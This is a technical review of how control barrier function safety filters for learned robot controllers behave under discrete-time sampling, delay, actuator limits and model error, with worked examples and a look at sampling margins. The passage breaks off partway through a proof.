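# Continuous-time safety proofs and the discrete-time learned controllers that run under them

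## What a continuous-time safety proof promises and how a digital controller runs

A safety proof for a robot or vehicle is a mathematical argument that if the machine starts in an acceptable state, it stays in one. The proof covers a physical process that changes continuously, such as a car closing on the car ahead, and a control law, the rule that turns the current state of that process into a command for motors or brakes. Most such proofs assume that the control law updates its command at every instant. On a real machine, the control law is a program that reads sensors, computes for some milliseconds, and sends a command that stays in force until the next one is ready.

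The program now often includes a learned controller, a control law (usually a neural network) produced by training rather than derived. Training alone does not guarantee safety. *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) makes this point about learned navigation policies ("policy" is the usual word for a learned control law) and notes that engineers commonly add a safety filter, a program that replaces a proposed input with the closest one that satisfies a safety condition. Any safety guarantee the machine has then comes from the filter and depends on a theorem about continuous time.

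### The barrier condition

The theorem starts from a model of the form

x' = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, x' is its rate of change, and u is the input. The function f describes how the state moves under zero input, and g describes how strongly each component of the input pushes on it. Control theorists call such a system control-affine, because the input enters only through multiplication by g(x), never inside a square or a sine. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a following car as their first example. Its state consists of its own speed v, the speed v_l of the car ahead and the gap D between them, and its input u is the force at the wheels. With mass M, drag F_r and lead-car acceleration a_L, the model reads

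v' = (u − F_r)/M,  v_l' = a_L,  D' = v_l − v.

The designer also picks a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the acceptable states and negative elsewhere. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. For the car, Ames and colleagues take h = D − 1.8v, with D in metres and v in metres per second. The condition h ≥ 0 is then the drivers' rule that the gap in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in km/h. The goal is to prove that the safe set is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

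By the chain rule, h changes at the rate

h' = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u.

The two new symbols are Lie derivatives. L_f h is the rate at which h changes through the system's own drift, and L_g h is the amount by which one unit of input alters that rate. For the car, L_f h = v_l − v + 1.8F_r/M and L_g h = −1.8/M, so every extra newton of forward force makes h fall faster. The barrier condition is the inequality

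L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set h may fall quickly; at the boundary it may not fall at all. In the simplest case, α(h) = γh with a constant γ, the condition implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), a curve that sinks towards zero without reaching it. If some admissible input satisfies the inequality at every state, h is a control barrier function, or CBF.

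If drag is ignored and γ is 1 per second, the condition caps the car's acceleration at (v_l − v + h)/1.8. A car doing 22 m/s behind one doing a steady 10 m/s may accelerate at up to 4.7 m/s² when the gap is 60 m. At 50 m it has to brake at 0.9 m/s² or more, and at 39.6 m, where h is zero, it has to brake at 6.7 m/s² or more.

The boundary part of this condition goes back to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a set of this kind is invariant exactly when h' ≥ 0 everywhere on its boundary. Others, among them Bony and Brezis around 1970, rediscovered the result independently (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019, *Control Barrier Functions*). In the 2000s, researchers verifying systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching introduced barrier certificates, functions that prove a system without inputs safe. The list of such work in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*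 (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) begins with Prajna and Jadbabaie in 2004. Wieland and Allgöwer added a control input in 2007. Their condition amounted to h' ≥ 0 throughout the set, so the state could never move closer to the boundary, however far away it was. In the following decade, Ames and co-workers introduced the term −α(h), which lifts that restriction.

### The filter, the theorem and its assumptions

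Suppose a learned controller outputs the input k(x). The filter solves a small optimisation problem at the current state:

minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program (QP), a problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. With a single constraint and no limits on u, one can solve it by hand. The slack of the proposal is s = L_f h + L_g h k(x) + α(h). If s ≥ 0, the filter leaves the proposal unchanged. If s < 0, it adds the smallest correction that restores the inequality, which has size |s|/‖L_g h‖ and points in the direction of L_g h. The method suits learned controllers because the filter needs no access to the inside of the network.

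In the 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues, the theorem is that if h is a CBF whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary of the safe set, then any Lipschitz continuous control law that satisfies the barrier condition makes the safe set forward invariant. On the boundary, where h = 0, the condition becomes h' ≥ 0, and invariance follows from Nagumo's theorem. Such a control law also makes the safe set attractive, so a state that a disturbance has pushed out of the set moves back towards it. Conversely, if some control law keeps a closed and bounded safe set invariant, then h is a CBF on that set, so the condition excludes no problem that another method could have solved.

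Four assumptions carry the conclusion.

1. The condition holds at every instant, for the state at that instant. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...*, put it bluntly: to keep the guarantee, the filter would have to solve its QP infinitely fast.

2. The control law is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state a small change in the state changes the input by at most a fixed multiple of that change. This secures a unique solution of the equations of motion, without which there is no definite trajectory to reason about. Ames and colleagues proved in 2016 that their QP yields such a law when its ingredients are themselves locally Lipschitz and L_g h does not vanish inside the safe set. Once they added limits on the input as further constraints, the continuity was, in their words, "not currently assured".

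3. The model is exact. Both f and g appear in the inequality that the filter checks, so an error in either shifts the inequality. The attraction just mentioned gives some relief, and *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a somewhat larger set stays invariant in the presence of disturbances.

4. The required input is available. The definition of a CBF asks for an input within the admissible range, whereas the plain QP above has no range at all. The braking at 6.7 m/s² in the example is within reach of a car on dry asphalt and out of reach on ice.

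### Relative degree

A fifth requirement is that the input must appear in the first derivative of h. Suppose the designer of the car's filter had chosen the more obvious h = D − 5, which means "stay at least five metres away". Then h' = v_l − v, which does not contain the wheel force u, because braking changes the closing speed over time rather than instantly. The input first appears in the second derivative, h'' = a_L − (u − F_r)/M. The relative degree of h is the number of differentiations needed for the input to appear. It is two for D − 5 and one for D − 1.8v, which contains the speed. When the relative degree exceeds one, L_g h is zero and no choice of u affects the barrier condition. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that even unlimited actuation would not help.

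Most constraints on robots concern position, so this is the normal case. One remedy is to build speed into h, as the headway rule does. Another is the exponential CBF, described in the 2019 overview, which replaces h with ν = h' + p₁h. This function has relative degree one, and the method imposes the barrier condition on it with a second rate p₂. Both rates must be positive, and the starting state must satisfy ν ≥ 0, so p₁ must be at least −h'/h at the start. A car with 50 m to spare and a closing speed of 12 m/s needs p₁ ≥ 0.24 per second. This requirement shrinks the set of permitted starting states, since a car with 50 m to spare may be closing too fast for the chosen p₁.

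Relative degree can also change from state to state. Brunke and colleagues simulated a linear quadrotor model they had identified from flight data, with an elliptical safe set. In their model, L_g h is proportional to the speed, so it vanishes when the speed is zero. At such a state the inequality holds for any input, and the filter passes the proposed input through unchanged. The state left the safe set even though the filter ran every millisecond. A continuous-time filter would pass that input through only for an instant, but a digital one holds it for at least one full period.

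### The control stack of a learned controller

A learned controller usually runs several programs in sequence between sensor and motor. Sensing and state estimation turn camera images, joint angles and accelerations into an estimate of x. The network turns that estimate, or the raw images, into a proposed action, and the filter corrects it. A low-level loop then drives the motors. This loop is often a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which converts the error in a joint's angle and speed into a torque.

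Each layer uses a zero-order hold, which means it computes a value at each update instant and keeps it constant until the next. The control input is therefore u(t) = u_k for kT ≤ t < (k+1)T, where T is the sampling period and 1/T is the control rate. A physical process under such a controller is a sampled-data system, since the process evolves continuously while the controller takes measurements and updates its output only at separate instants.

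The rates differ by a factor of several hundred, even among filters. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a slow filter that runs above a walking policy on a four-legged robot and simulates five footsteps ahead instead of checking a barrier condition. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a fast one that solves the barrier QP in every cycle of the torque loop on a humanoid with 33 joints. Systems such as π0, a network that maps images and an instruction to robot motions, run at rates between these two. π0 outputs a chunk of 50 actions, and the robot carries out some of them before the network computes again. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collect the figures for π0 and several others in *Physical AI*.

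| Layer | System | Rate | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| State estimation | Racing drone, camera and inertial sensors (Gao and colleagues) | 100 Hz | 10 ms |
| Network | π0, new chunk after 25 actions at 50 Hz (Gao and colleagues) | 2 Hz | 500 ms |
| Network | Walking policy of a quadruped (*Shield-Loco*) | 50 Hz | 20 ms |
| Filter | Predictive filter above that policy (*Shield-Loco*) | 3 Hz | 333 ms |
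| Filter and torque loop | 33-joint humanoid (*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*) | 2 kHz | 0.5 ms |
| Low-level loop | Position control of a robot hand under a 10 Hz planner (Gao and colleagues) | 1 kHz | 1 ms |

What u, f and g stand for in the theorem depends on where the filter sits in the control stack. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) reports safety constraints at every level, from motion planning down to whole-body commands. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) places the filter high in the stack, where it changes the forward, sideways and turning speeds that a humanoid's onboard walking controller then has to carry out. *SAFTER* (2026) uses the same layout on a quadruped, above a frozen walking policy. For such a filter,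 u is a requested velocity, and f and g have to describe the robot together with its walking controller, which may itself be a neural network. The condition that the required input is available then means that the walking controller actually delivers the requested velocity.

Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026), in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, apply a filter to the network's output, which is a set of target angles for the joints. The program computes the torques the motors' PD controllers would produce from those targets, clips them to the torque limits, and filters them through a barrier QP built on the robot's full dynamics. It then converts the safe torques back into target angles, because the robot (a Unitree G1) does not offer a suitable torque interface. The QP can run at more than 1 kHz. After the conversion, the target angle is what stays constant between updates,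 so the torque drifts away from the certified value as soon as the joint moves. The zero-order hold formula does not account for this drift.

### Which departure breaks which assumption

A finite control rate breaks the first assumption. In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) state that meeting the barrier condition only at the update instants does not suffice for safety. Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s, 18 m behind a car doing 15 m/s, so that h = 0. The condition allows an acceleration of 2.8 m/s² because the gap is widening. If the car holds that acceleration, the headway it needs grows faster than the gap, and h falls below zero at once, by 1.4t² metres after t seconds. The violation reaches half a millimetre with updates every 20 ms, and 35 cm with updates every half second. Bounds on this error exist for general systems, and they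 shrink as the update period T gets shorter. The second assumption is less affected. A held input changes in steps and is no longer a continuous function of the state, but Breeden and colleagues note that the equations of motion still have a unique solution if the inputs are bounded.

Delay also breaks the first assumption, and a higher rate does not fix this. The input delay τ is the time from measuring the state to the resulting input acting on the machine, and during that time the filter's inequality refers to a past state. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the network needs 100 ms per inference and the robot executes one action every 20 ms. The first action is based on an observation 100 ms old and the next on one 120 ms old, even though the robot receives commands at 50 Hz. If it executes 25 actions before the next chunk arrives, the last one is based on an observation 580 ms old.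 The car that closes at 12 m/s covers almost 7 m of the gap in that time.

Actuator limits break the fourth assumption. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, warn that a filter's QP may have no solution once safety and actuator constraints conflict. Implementers still need the QP to return a command, so many, including Morton and colleagues, relax the safety constraint and penalize the relaxation. This keeps the QP solvable but, as Morton and colleagues say of their kinematic version, makes the guarantee soft. The theorem does not apply while the constraint is relaxed, which tends to be when the system is in danger. The alternative is to shrink the safe set in advance to states from which a fixed backup controller, such as full braking, can still prevent harm.

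Integration drift, the difference between the true motion and the motion that a numerical integrator computes with finite steps, breaks the third assumption. It matters wherever a program computes h or a prediction by simulation. Programs do this to check discrete-time barrier conditions, which compare h at one update with h at the next. Semi-implicit Euler, a common scheme in physics simulators, lowers the car's speed first and then moves the car at the lower speed for the whole step. Under constant braking, it underestimates the stopping distance by half a step's travel at the initial speed, which is an error in the unsafe direction. At 22 m/s with 20 ms steps, the error is 22 cm.

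Ordinary model error also breaks the third assumption, even before discretisation. Samari and colleagues observe that accurate models are often unavailable, and that the available ones tend to be either incomplete or too complex to use. Morton and colleagues show two forms of model error on a humanoid. In one test, their filter kept the robot's centre of mass over its feet in a model that ignored the contact between feet and floor. When they included that contact in the motion but not in the barrier condition, the robot violated the constraint. In the other test, the robot made a chopping motion above a table. The filter made the reference motion safe, but the network tracking it overshot, and the hand entered the forbidden region. Adding the filter after the network, at torque level, kept the hand out whether or not the reference was safe. A filter there can correct the network's tracking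 errors, but its barrier condition depends on the masses, contacts and motor gains of the whole robot.

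## The view that a fast enough control rate is sufficient

The simplest response to these departures is to run the controller faster. The designer derives the safety filter in continuous time, runs it a few hundred times a second or more, and accepts that the machine may stray slightly outside the safe set. Brunke and colleagues criticise this practice but grant that it has led to many successful systems, especially at short sampling periods.

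The argument for this view is that the state can change only a little during one hold. If the state never changes faster than some speed V, then over a hold of length T it moves at most VT from the state the filter last measured. If the filter's output also varies smoothly with the state, the held input differs from the one the filter would now choose by at most a multiple of T. The error in the rate at which h falls is then also at most a multiple of T, so halving T halves the bound on the error.

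### A point on the edge of a disk

The size of the error can be calculated exactly in a small example. A point in the plane has position x, and the controller commands its velocity directly, so x' = u. The safe set is the unit disk, with h = 1 − |x|². Then h' = −2x·u, and with α(h) = γh the barrier condition is −2x·u ≥ −γh. Suppose the proposed input drives the point around the edge of the disk at speed 1. This velocity is tangent to the circle, so h' = 0 and the condition holds. A filter that updated the input at every instant would let the point circle forever at h = 0.

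A digital filter holds the velocity for a time T, and the point moves in a straight line to x + Tu. There

h(next) = 1 − |x + Tu|² = h − 2T x·u − T²|u|².

While the filter is active it picks the input that meets the condition with equality, −2x·u = −γh. Substituting this gives

h(next) = (1 − γT)h − T²|u|².

The last term is the cost of following a curved edge in straight pieces. The first term pulls h back towards zero. The two balance when h(next) = h, which happens at

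h = −T|u|²/γ.

Suppose |u| = 1 and γ = 10 per second, and ignore the slight increase in speed that the filter's inward correction causes. With T = 0.1 s, the factor 1 − γT is zero, so the first step takes the point to h = −0.01, where it stays. On a disk of radius one metre, this is 5 mm outside the boundary. With T = 0.01 s, h approaches −0.001, or half a millimetre outside, and gets nine tenths of the way there in 22 updates. The violation shrinks in proportion to T but is not zero for any positive T.

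A point that starts inside the disk still leaves it if the proposal keeps pushing outward. With T = 0.01 s, a point that starts at h = 0.1 crosses the edge on its 44th update if the filter stays active, and it settles at the same h = −0.001. Once settled, it also stays outside the disk between updates. It moves along chords of a slightly larger circle, and with T = 0.1 s even the middle of each chord has h = −0.0075.

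The formula suggests that a designer could raise γ instead of the rate, but the recursion converges only while γT is below 2. At γ = 10, any period above 0.2 s produces growing swings. Choosing γ = 1/T gives a balance value of −T²|u|², which shrinks much faster than T. However, a large γ lets the point approach the edge at high speed and then requires it to turn almost within one update, which is possible for a point whose velocity changes on command but not for a car.

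The violation comes entirely from the curvature of the edge. Replace the disk by a straight wall and the T²|u|² term disappears, leaving h(next) = (1 − γT)h, which stays nonnegative for every T up to 1/γ. In that case a fast enough rate removes the violation altogether. *Control-Aware Separating Hyperplanes for Control Barrier Functions in Planar Navigation* (2026) contains a proof of the same kind for a robot that commands acceleration, where h has relative degree two. The method separates the robot from each obstacle by a straight line, and it uses two rates p₁ and p₂ like those of the exponential CBF. If the conditions hold at an update, h stays nonnegative through the whole hold provided that

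T ≤ (√(p₂² + 2p₁(p₁ + p₂)) − p₂) / (p₁(p₁ + p₂)).

When both rates are 10 per second, the limit is 62 ms, which is a control rate of only 16 Hz. The proof assumes that the line stays fixed and the obstacle moves at constant velocity during the hold.

### Input-to-state safety and the enlarged safe set

For general systems the argument runs through input-to-state safety, a robustness property that *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) introduced on the model of a much older idea from stability theory. Suppose the machine receives u + μ instead of u, where μ is a bounded disturbance. The barrier condition then weakens to

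h' ≥ −α(h) − ι(|μ|),

where ι is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The original safe set may no longer be invariant, but a larger set {h ≥ −d} is, and d shrinks to zero with the size of the disturbance. A system with this property is input-to-state safe.

The disturbance can have any source. In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022), it is the difference between the acceleration a filter commanded and the acceleration a real automated truck delivered. The idea also applies to sampling, with the disturbance defined as the difference between the held input and the input the filter would now choose.

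Practical safety means that the state stays inside a slightly enlarged safe set, and that a high enough sampling frequency makes the enlargement as small as one likes. Engineers had long relied on this property, but Bahati, Ong and Ames found no mathematical formalisation of the reasons usually given for it. They supplied one, with a two-step proof, in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, presented at a 2024 control conference.

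The first step bounds the effect of an old measurement. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the controller, the most by which its output can change per unit of change in the state, and let G be an upper bound on ‖L_g h‖. If the state has moved a distance e since the last update, the held input differs from the current one by at most Le, so

h' ≥ −α(h) − LGe.

The second step bounds e. If the state never changes faster than V, then e ≤ VT. Putting the two together gives the theorem: for every d > 0 there is a sampling period T > 0 small enough that the enlarged set {h ≥ −d} is forward invariant. With α(h) = γh, it is enough that

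T ≤ γd / (LGV),

or, read the other way, the excess d need be no larger than LGVT/γ. L, G and V have to hold on the enlarged set, which is slightly circular, and the proof handles this by assuming that L_g h is itself Lipschitz and that the level curves of h near the boundary lie close to it.

The bound is loose on the disk, where G is about 2 and V is about 1. L is about 10, because outside the disk the filter's inward push grows by γ for every unit of distance. At T = 0.01 s the theorem therefore allows an excess of about 0.02, twenty times what the recursion gives. The bound also assumes that the state always moves away from its last measured position at top speed. Bahati and colleagues acknowledge that constants such as L and V are hard to obtain in practice. Without them, the theorem guarantees that a fast enough rate exists, but the engineer has to guess what it is.

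The scaling holds widely. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) finds it in a model of an electricity grid, where the safe set describes permitted frequencies and voltages and the power-flow equations constrain the state at every moment. When the command is held between updates, the safe set inflates by an amount at most proportional to T.

How much the excess matters depends on what h = 0 stands for. For a headway rule such as D − 1.8v, a slightly negative h means a car is following a little too closely. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) includes a simulation in which a disturbance pushes a truck's h just below zero without causing a collision. A setting robust enough to prevent the dip makes the truck keep a larger distance. If h = 0 means contact with a wall, any negative h is a collision. Bahati and colleagues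 simulated a car that starts exactly on the boundary of a headway rule, and it violated the rule at every sampling frequency they tried. They removed the violation by adding a term to the controller that acts as a margin.

### A racing drone at 400 Hz

*Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022) gives the most impressive demonstration, a filter that keeps a seven-inch racing drone inside a box in the air while a human pilot flies it as hard as possible. The filter runs on a ten-gram microcontroller at 400 Hz, the rate at which fresh navigation data arrive, and each run takes about 0.35 ms of the 2.5 ms period. It adjusts the pilot's throttle and angular-rate commands, and the drone's ordinary flight controller tracks the adjusted commands at 8 kHz.

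At every update the program simulates a backup controller that stops the drone and moves it away from a nearby wall. It takes the smallest value of h along that simulated stop, h_I, and also checks that the drone reaches a near standstill by the end. It then blends the two commands,

u = w·u_pilot + (1 − w)·u_backup, with w = 1 − exp(−βh_I/v),

where v is the speed towards the wall and β a tuning constant. Far from the wall w is close to 1 and the pilot has full control. As h_I falls to zero the backup controller takes over.

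| Test | Top speed | Closest approach to the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, simulation | 107 km/h | 0.12 m |
| Horizontal, flight | 104 km/h | 1.7 m |
| Free fall from 70 m, simulation | 70 km/h | 1.2 m |
| Free fall from 70 m, flight | 60 km/h | 1.3 m |

In the horizontal flight, the drone began to brake 15 m from the barrier and stopped in about 13 m, an average deceleration of more than 3 g, while the pilot tried to push through. In the free fall, the pilot sent no commands, as if the radio had failed, and the filter stopped the drone's fall 1.8 m above the ground, with the barrier set at 0.5 m. In each of four further flights, a barrier engaged two to four times, and the drone never left the box.

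At 104 km/h the drone covers 7 cm between filter updates, so the effect of the hold is small beside a clearance of 1.7 m. This is good evidence that a filter without correction for sampling can work at high speed. It is weaker evidence for the barrier condition, because the filter solves no quadratic program and never computes L_g h, so it avoids errors involving relative degree. Singletary and colleagues also prove that the blended command is locally Lipschitz, which the argument from small errors requires. When they compared the blend with a barrier QP on a simulated pendulum, the QP's output oscillated near the boundary once they raised its gain, and the blend's did not. The QP has the advantage of allowing fast motion along the boundary, whereas the blend slows motion in every direction.

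### When the filter goes inactive

Brunke and colleagues' objection concerns the QP filter. In their quadrotor simulation, which has a 1 ms period, the filter is inactive at zero speed and lets any proposed input through. The proposed input was a constant −0.1, but the filtered input swung between −3.20 and 2.04 before the state left the safe set. This is chattering, in which the filter switches frequently between active and inactive, causing high-frequency changes in the input.

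Their safe set explains the swings. With position p and speed v, it is the ellipse h = 1 − 1.31p² − 4v². The filter pushes the state along the edge of the ellipse towards its left tip, where p = −0.87 and v = 0, and there one hold of the unfiltered proposal carries the state just outside. Now h is slightly negative and the barrier condition demands that it rise. Solving the condition for the acceleration v' gives

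v' ≥ 0.29 + |h|/(8|v|) if v < 0,  v' ≤ 0.29 − |h|/(8v) if v > 0.

Both bounds contain |h| divided by a speed close to zero, so the required input can be very large, and its sign changes with the sign of v. The second bound is counterproductive when the vehicle is drifting slowly back towards the safe region, where v > 0. The filter then stops the vehicle, because lowering the speed is the quickest way to raise h. Together, the two bounds therefore keep the speed near zero while the vehicle remains outside the safe region.

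The hardware test used a Crazyflie, a 33-gram miniature quadrotor that moved only vertically, and a far longer sampling period of 0.167 s. A filter was meant to keep the quadrotor off the floor. The quadrotor hovered at 1.25 m, and the uncertified policy then commanded 5% less thrust than hovering needs. Near the inactive states, the filtered command alternated between −14% and +37% of the vehicle's weight, and the quadrotor left the safe set.

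Brunke and colleagues tried three remedies, both in simulation and in flight:

- Adding a penalty to the QP. The extra term pulls the solution towards a known safe input, here plain hovering, with a weight that grows as 1/‖L_g h‖². This stopped the chattering in simulation. In flight it shrank the alternation to between −0.16% and +2% of the weight, and the quadrotor stayed inside.
- Rotating the ellipse by 30 degrees, which moves the inactive states. The simulated vehicle passed through them early, while the proposal was harmless, and the real one ended in a hover with no chattering.
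- Replacing the ellipse by straight constraints, seven in simulation and five in flight, chosen so that L_g h is never zero. The chattering went away, at the cost of a large part of the original set. The quadrotor briefly crossed the new, smaller boundary but stayed inside the old one.

All three change the filter or the safe set and leave the control rate alone. The penalty takes the least computation, and they recommend it when the state has many dimensions or the safe set changes during operation, since finding the inactive states may then be infeasible. It needs a backup input that leads the system out of those states; otherwise the filter keeps using the backup permanently.

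### Whether sampling or the Lipschitz assumption is at fault

A safety filter can fail even when it runs faster than once per millisecond. In *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024) simulated a filter at 10 kHz on a double integrator, a mass whose acceleration is the input, with an elliptical safe set and a constant push of −1. The filter chattered, and the state left the set.

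A single bad step at that rate is harmless. From the left tip of their ellipse, one hold takes h from zero to −3T², which is −3 × 10⁻⁸. But the steps repeat, and the guarantee does not cover the repeated steps. Their bound on T, like that of Bahati and colleagues, has the Lipschitz constant of the filtered controller in the denominator, and chattering makes that constant so large that the bound is too small to use.

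Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés (2023), in *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers*, traced the problem to the continuous-time filter itself. For a double integrator confined to the unit disk, with h = 1 − p² − v², the filter is discontinuous at the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Just outside the disk at these states, no input satisfies the barrier condition, because h' is zero at zero speed whatever the input. They also proved that the filter is locally Lipschitz everywhere in the safe set if L_f h is strictly positive at each boundary state where L_g h vanishes, meaning that the drift alone carries the state inward. Where both are zero, the filter may jump. Those states depend only on the shape of the safe set, so neither a different α nor a different h for the same set removes them.

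If the input acts with a strength proportional to v² instead of a constant strength, the same disk leads to a filter whose output grows without bound near (1, 0), which is worse than a jump. Alyaseen and colleagues show that in such a case no bounded controller can satisfy the condition everywhere in the set.

In these examples, the Lipschitz assumption fails even before sampling is considered, so neither the continuous-time invariance theorem nor the argument that small errors have small effects applies to the filter. When the filter is sampled, this failure leads to a safety violation.

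This also explains why the rotation works. On the original ellipse, the boundary states with L_g h = 0 have zero speed, so L_f h is zero too. After the rotation, the states with L_g h = 0 lie on the line v = −0.35p. A vehicle at the right end is already moving left, a vehicle at the left end is moving right, and L_f h is positive at both. The follow-up work instead intersects two ellipses centred at opposite speeds, so that L_g h is never zero for both at once. At 10 kHz this required tightening the two barriers by only 0.0002 and 0.0007, and the simulated state stayed inside the set without chattering. On a real quadrotor with the filter at 60 Hz, the single ellipse led to oscillation and violations, while the pair kept the vehicle safe.

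### What a defender of fast rates can reply

The evidence mostly supports the view that the failure lies in the choice of safe set, and that the original argument holds when the set is sound. The disk with x' = u has no bad boundary states, and its excess falls smoothly with T. In the follow-up, Brunke and colleagues ran the pair of ellipses at 100 Hz. At that rate, the tightening their theorem requires makes the QP infeasible, so no guarantee applied, but the untightened filter behaved much as it had at 10 kHz. The rate at which the guarantee held was at least a hundred times the rate that worked.

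It is hard to tell whether a given set is sound. If the input matrix g is constant and the safe set is closed and bounded, as in most robot problems, every level curve of h inside the set contains at least one state where the filter is inactive. Whether that state is harmful depends on the drift there and on the machine's input limits. Except in simple cases, no formula lists these states, so the designer has to sample the state space or solve a set of nonlinear programs. This is easy for a vehicle with two state variables but may be infeasible for a humanoid.

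The constant L in the theorem is the Lipschitz constant of the filtered controller, which is the network's own wherever the filter leaves the proposal unchanged. A network can react sharply to small changes in its input, so a control rate that is fast enough for one trained network may be too slow for another on the same machine with the same filter. One can avoid L by bounding how much h' can change while the control input is held fixed, and adding that bound to the condition as a margin.

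Raising the rate also has a drawback when the measurements are noisy. *The Space-Time Transform* (Malik, 2026) treats the barrier condition as a memoryless filter that turns noise in the measured state into changes in the input. When h has a high relative degree, the condition depends on several derivatives, and each one amplifies fast noise further. Malik proves that for any actuator limit, some bounded noise signal makes the demanded input exceed it. The usual remedy is to smooth the measurements first, but this introduces a lag, so the true state can reach the boundary while the smoothed h is still positive. Malik instead builds the smoothing into the barrier condition. In simulations of a third-order system, this kept every run safe and cut the total variation of the input by more than 99% compared with conventional barrier methods.

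The same trade-off appears when a program estimates speed from two successive position readings. If each reading is accurate to 1 mm, the speed error can reach 2 mm divided by the time T between readings, which is 0.02 m/s at 10 Hz and 2 m/s at 1 kHz. As T shrinks, the error from holding the input falls but the speed error grows as 1/T, so without smoothing there is a rate beyond which running the filter faster makes it less safe.

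## The view that the barrier condition needs a margin for the sampling period

A designer who cannot raise the control rate, or whose sensors are too noisy for a higher one, can require more of the input at each update. This approach keeps the continuous-time barrier function and the filter's quadratic program and adds one term to the right-hand side of the condition:

L_f h(x_k) + L_g h(x_k)u_k ≥ −α(h(x_k)) + ν(T, x_k).

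Here x_k is the state at the k-th update and u_k is the input that the machine then holds for T seconds. Breeden and colleagues call ν the controller margin. It must be large enough to keep h nonnegative throughout the hold, however the state changes. The new term does not multiply u, so the problem is still a QP and takes no longer to solve.

The margin also removes the dependence on the Lipschitz constant of the filtered network, which caused trouble for the argument from fast rates. The proofs below cover every input within the actuator limits, so they hold however sharply u_k changes from one state to the next.

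The margin may put a strip of safe states next to the boundary out of reach. With α(h) = γh, the original condition prevents h from falling only where h = 0, while the tightened one prevents it wherever h is below ν/γ. The strip's width, ν/γ, is the physical margin. Two margins that keep a machine equally safe can produce strips of very different widths.

### Bounding how far the state travels

The surplus in the barrier condition is q(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)). The tightened condition requires the surplus to be at least ν at each update. If the surplus cannot fall by more than ν during the hold, it stays nonnegative, so the original condition holds at every instant and the continuous-time theorem applies unchanged. This argument needs a good bound on how far the surplus can fall during the hold.

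Shaw Cortez, Oetomo and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Mechanical Systems*, derived such a bound for robots. The only earlier treatment they found covered double integrators. Their argument has two steps. The surplus changes by at most K times the distance the state has moved, where K is the surplus's Lipschitz constant. The distance itself is at most (V/K')(e^(K'T) − 1), by a standard result on how quickly solutions of a differential equation separate. V is the top speed of the state, and K' is K without the part that comes from α. Multiplying the two gives

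ν = (KV/K')(e^(K'T) − 1).

They applied the method to a simulated robot hand with nine joints and three fingers that had to twist a block through 90 degrees, with an update every 3 ms. Under the manipulation controller alone, a contact point rolled off its fingertip after 0.93 s. With the filter, the hand kept its grip and stopped short of the requested angle, which it could not reach without losing the block. For this test, they treated the margin as a tuning parameter and set it to 0.0001 without evaluating the formula, while their allowances for model error ranged from 0.05 to 1 rad/s. The simulation is therefore good evidence for the filter but provides little evidence about the sampling margin.

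Breeden and colleagues noticed that the exponential is unnecessary. It would be needed if V were the speed at the moment of the update, because the state might then accelerate during the hold. But V is already the highest speed anywhere in the set, so the state moves at most VT, and

ν = KVT

is enough. Since e^y − 1 exceeds y for every positive y, this linear margin is always smaller than the exponential one. A local version takes K and V only over the states that the machine can reach before the next update.

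Even the local version is pessimistic, because a Lipschitz constant bounds the surplus as if all its parts fell at their steepest rates together while the state moved at top speed. The reachable-set margin, which Breeden and colleagues adapted from work by Singletary, Chen and Ames, is the worst case itself, the largest value of q(x_k, u) − q(z, u) over all states z reachable within the hold and all admissible inputs u. It never exceeds the linear margin, but it requires a maximisation at every update over a set that may be hard to compute. Any set that contains the reachable one also works, and for a spacecraft Breeden and colleagues used a ball around x_k.

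### Bounding the second derivative

The exponential, linear and reachable-set margins all keep the barrier condition true throughout the hold, which is more than safety requires. A machine is safe if h ≥ 0, and h may briefly fall faster than −α(h) allows without reaching zero. Breeden and colleagues' last margin uses this freedom. Let η be the largest value that −h'' can take over the reachable states and admissible inputs, or zero if h'' is never negative. Only curvature that lowers h counts. The condition is

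h'(x_k, u_k) ≥ −(c/T)h(x_k) + ½Tη,

where c is a constant between 0 and 1 (zero excluded), and the controller margin is ν = ½Tη.

The proof is short. Let s be the time since the update. The input is constant, so h' can fall only at the rate η:

h'(s) ≥ h'(0) − ηs.

Integrating once more gives

h(s) ≥ h(0) + h'(0)s − ½ηs².

Now replace h'(0) by the least value the condition permits:

h(s) ≥ (1 − cs/T)h(0) + ½ηs(T − s).

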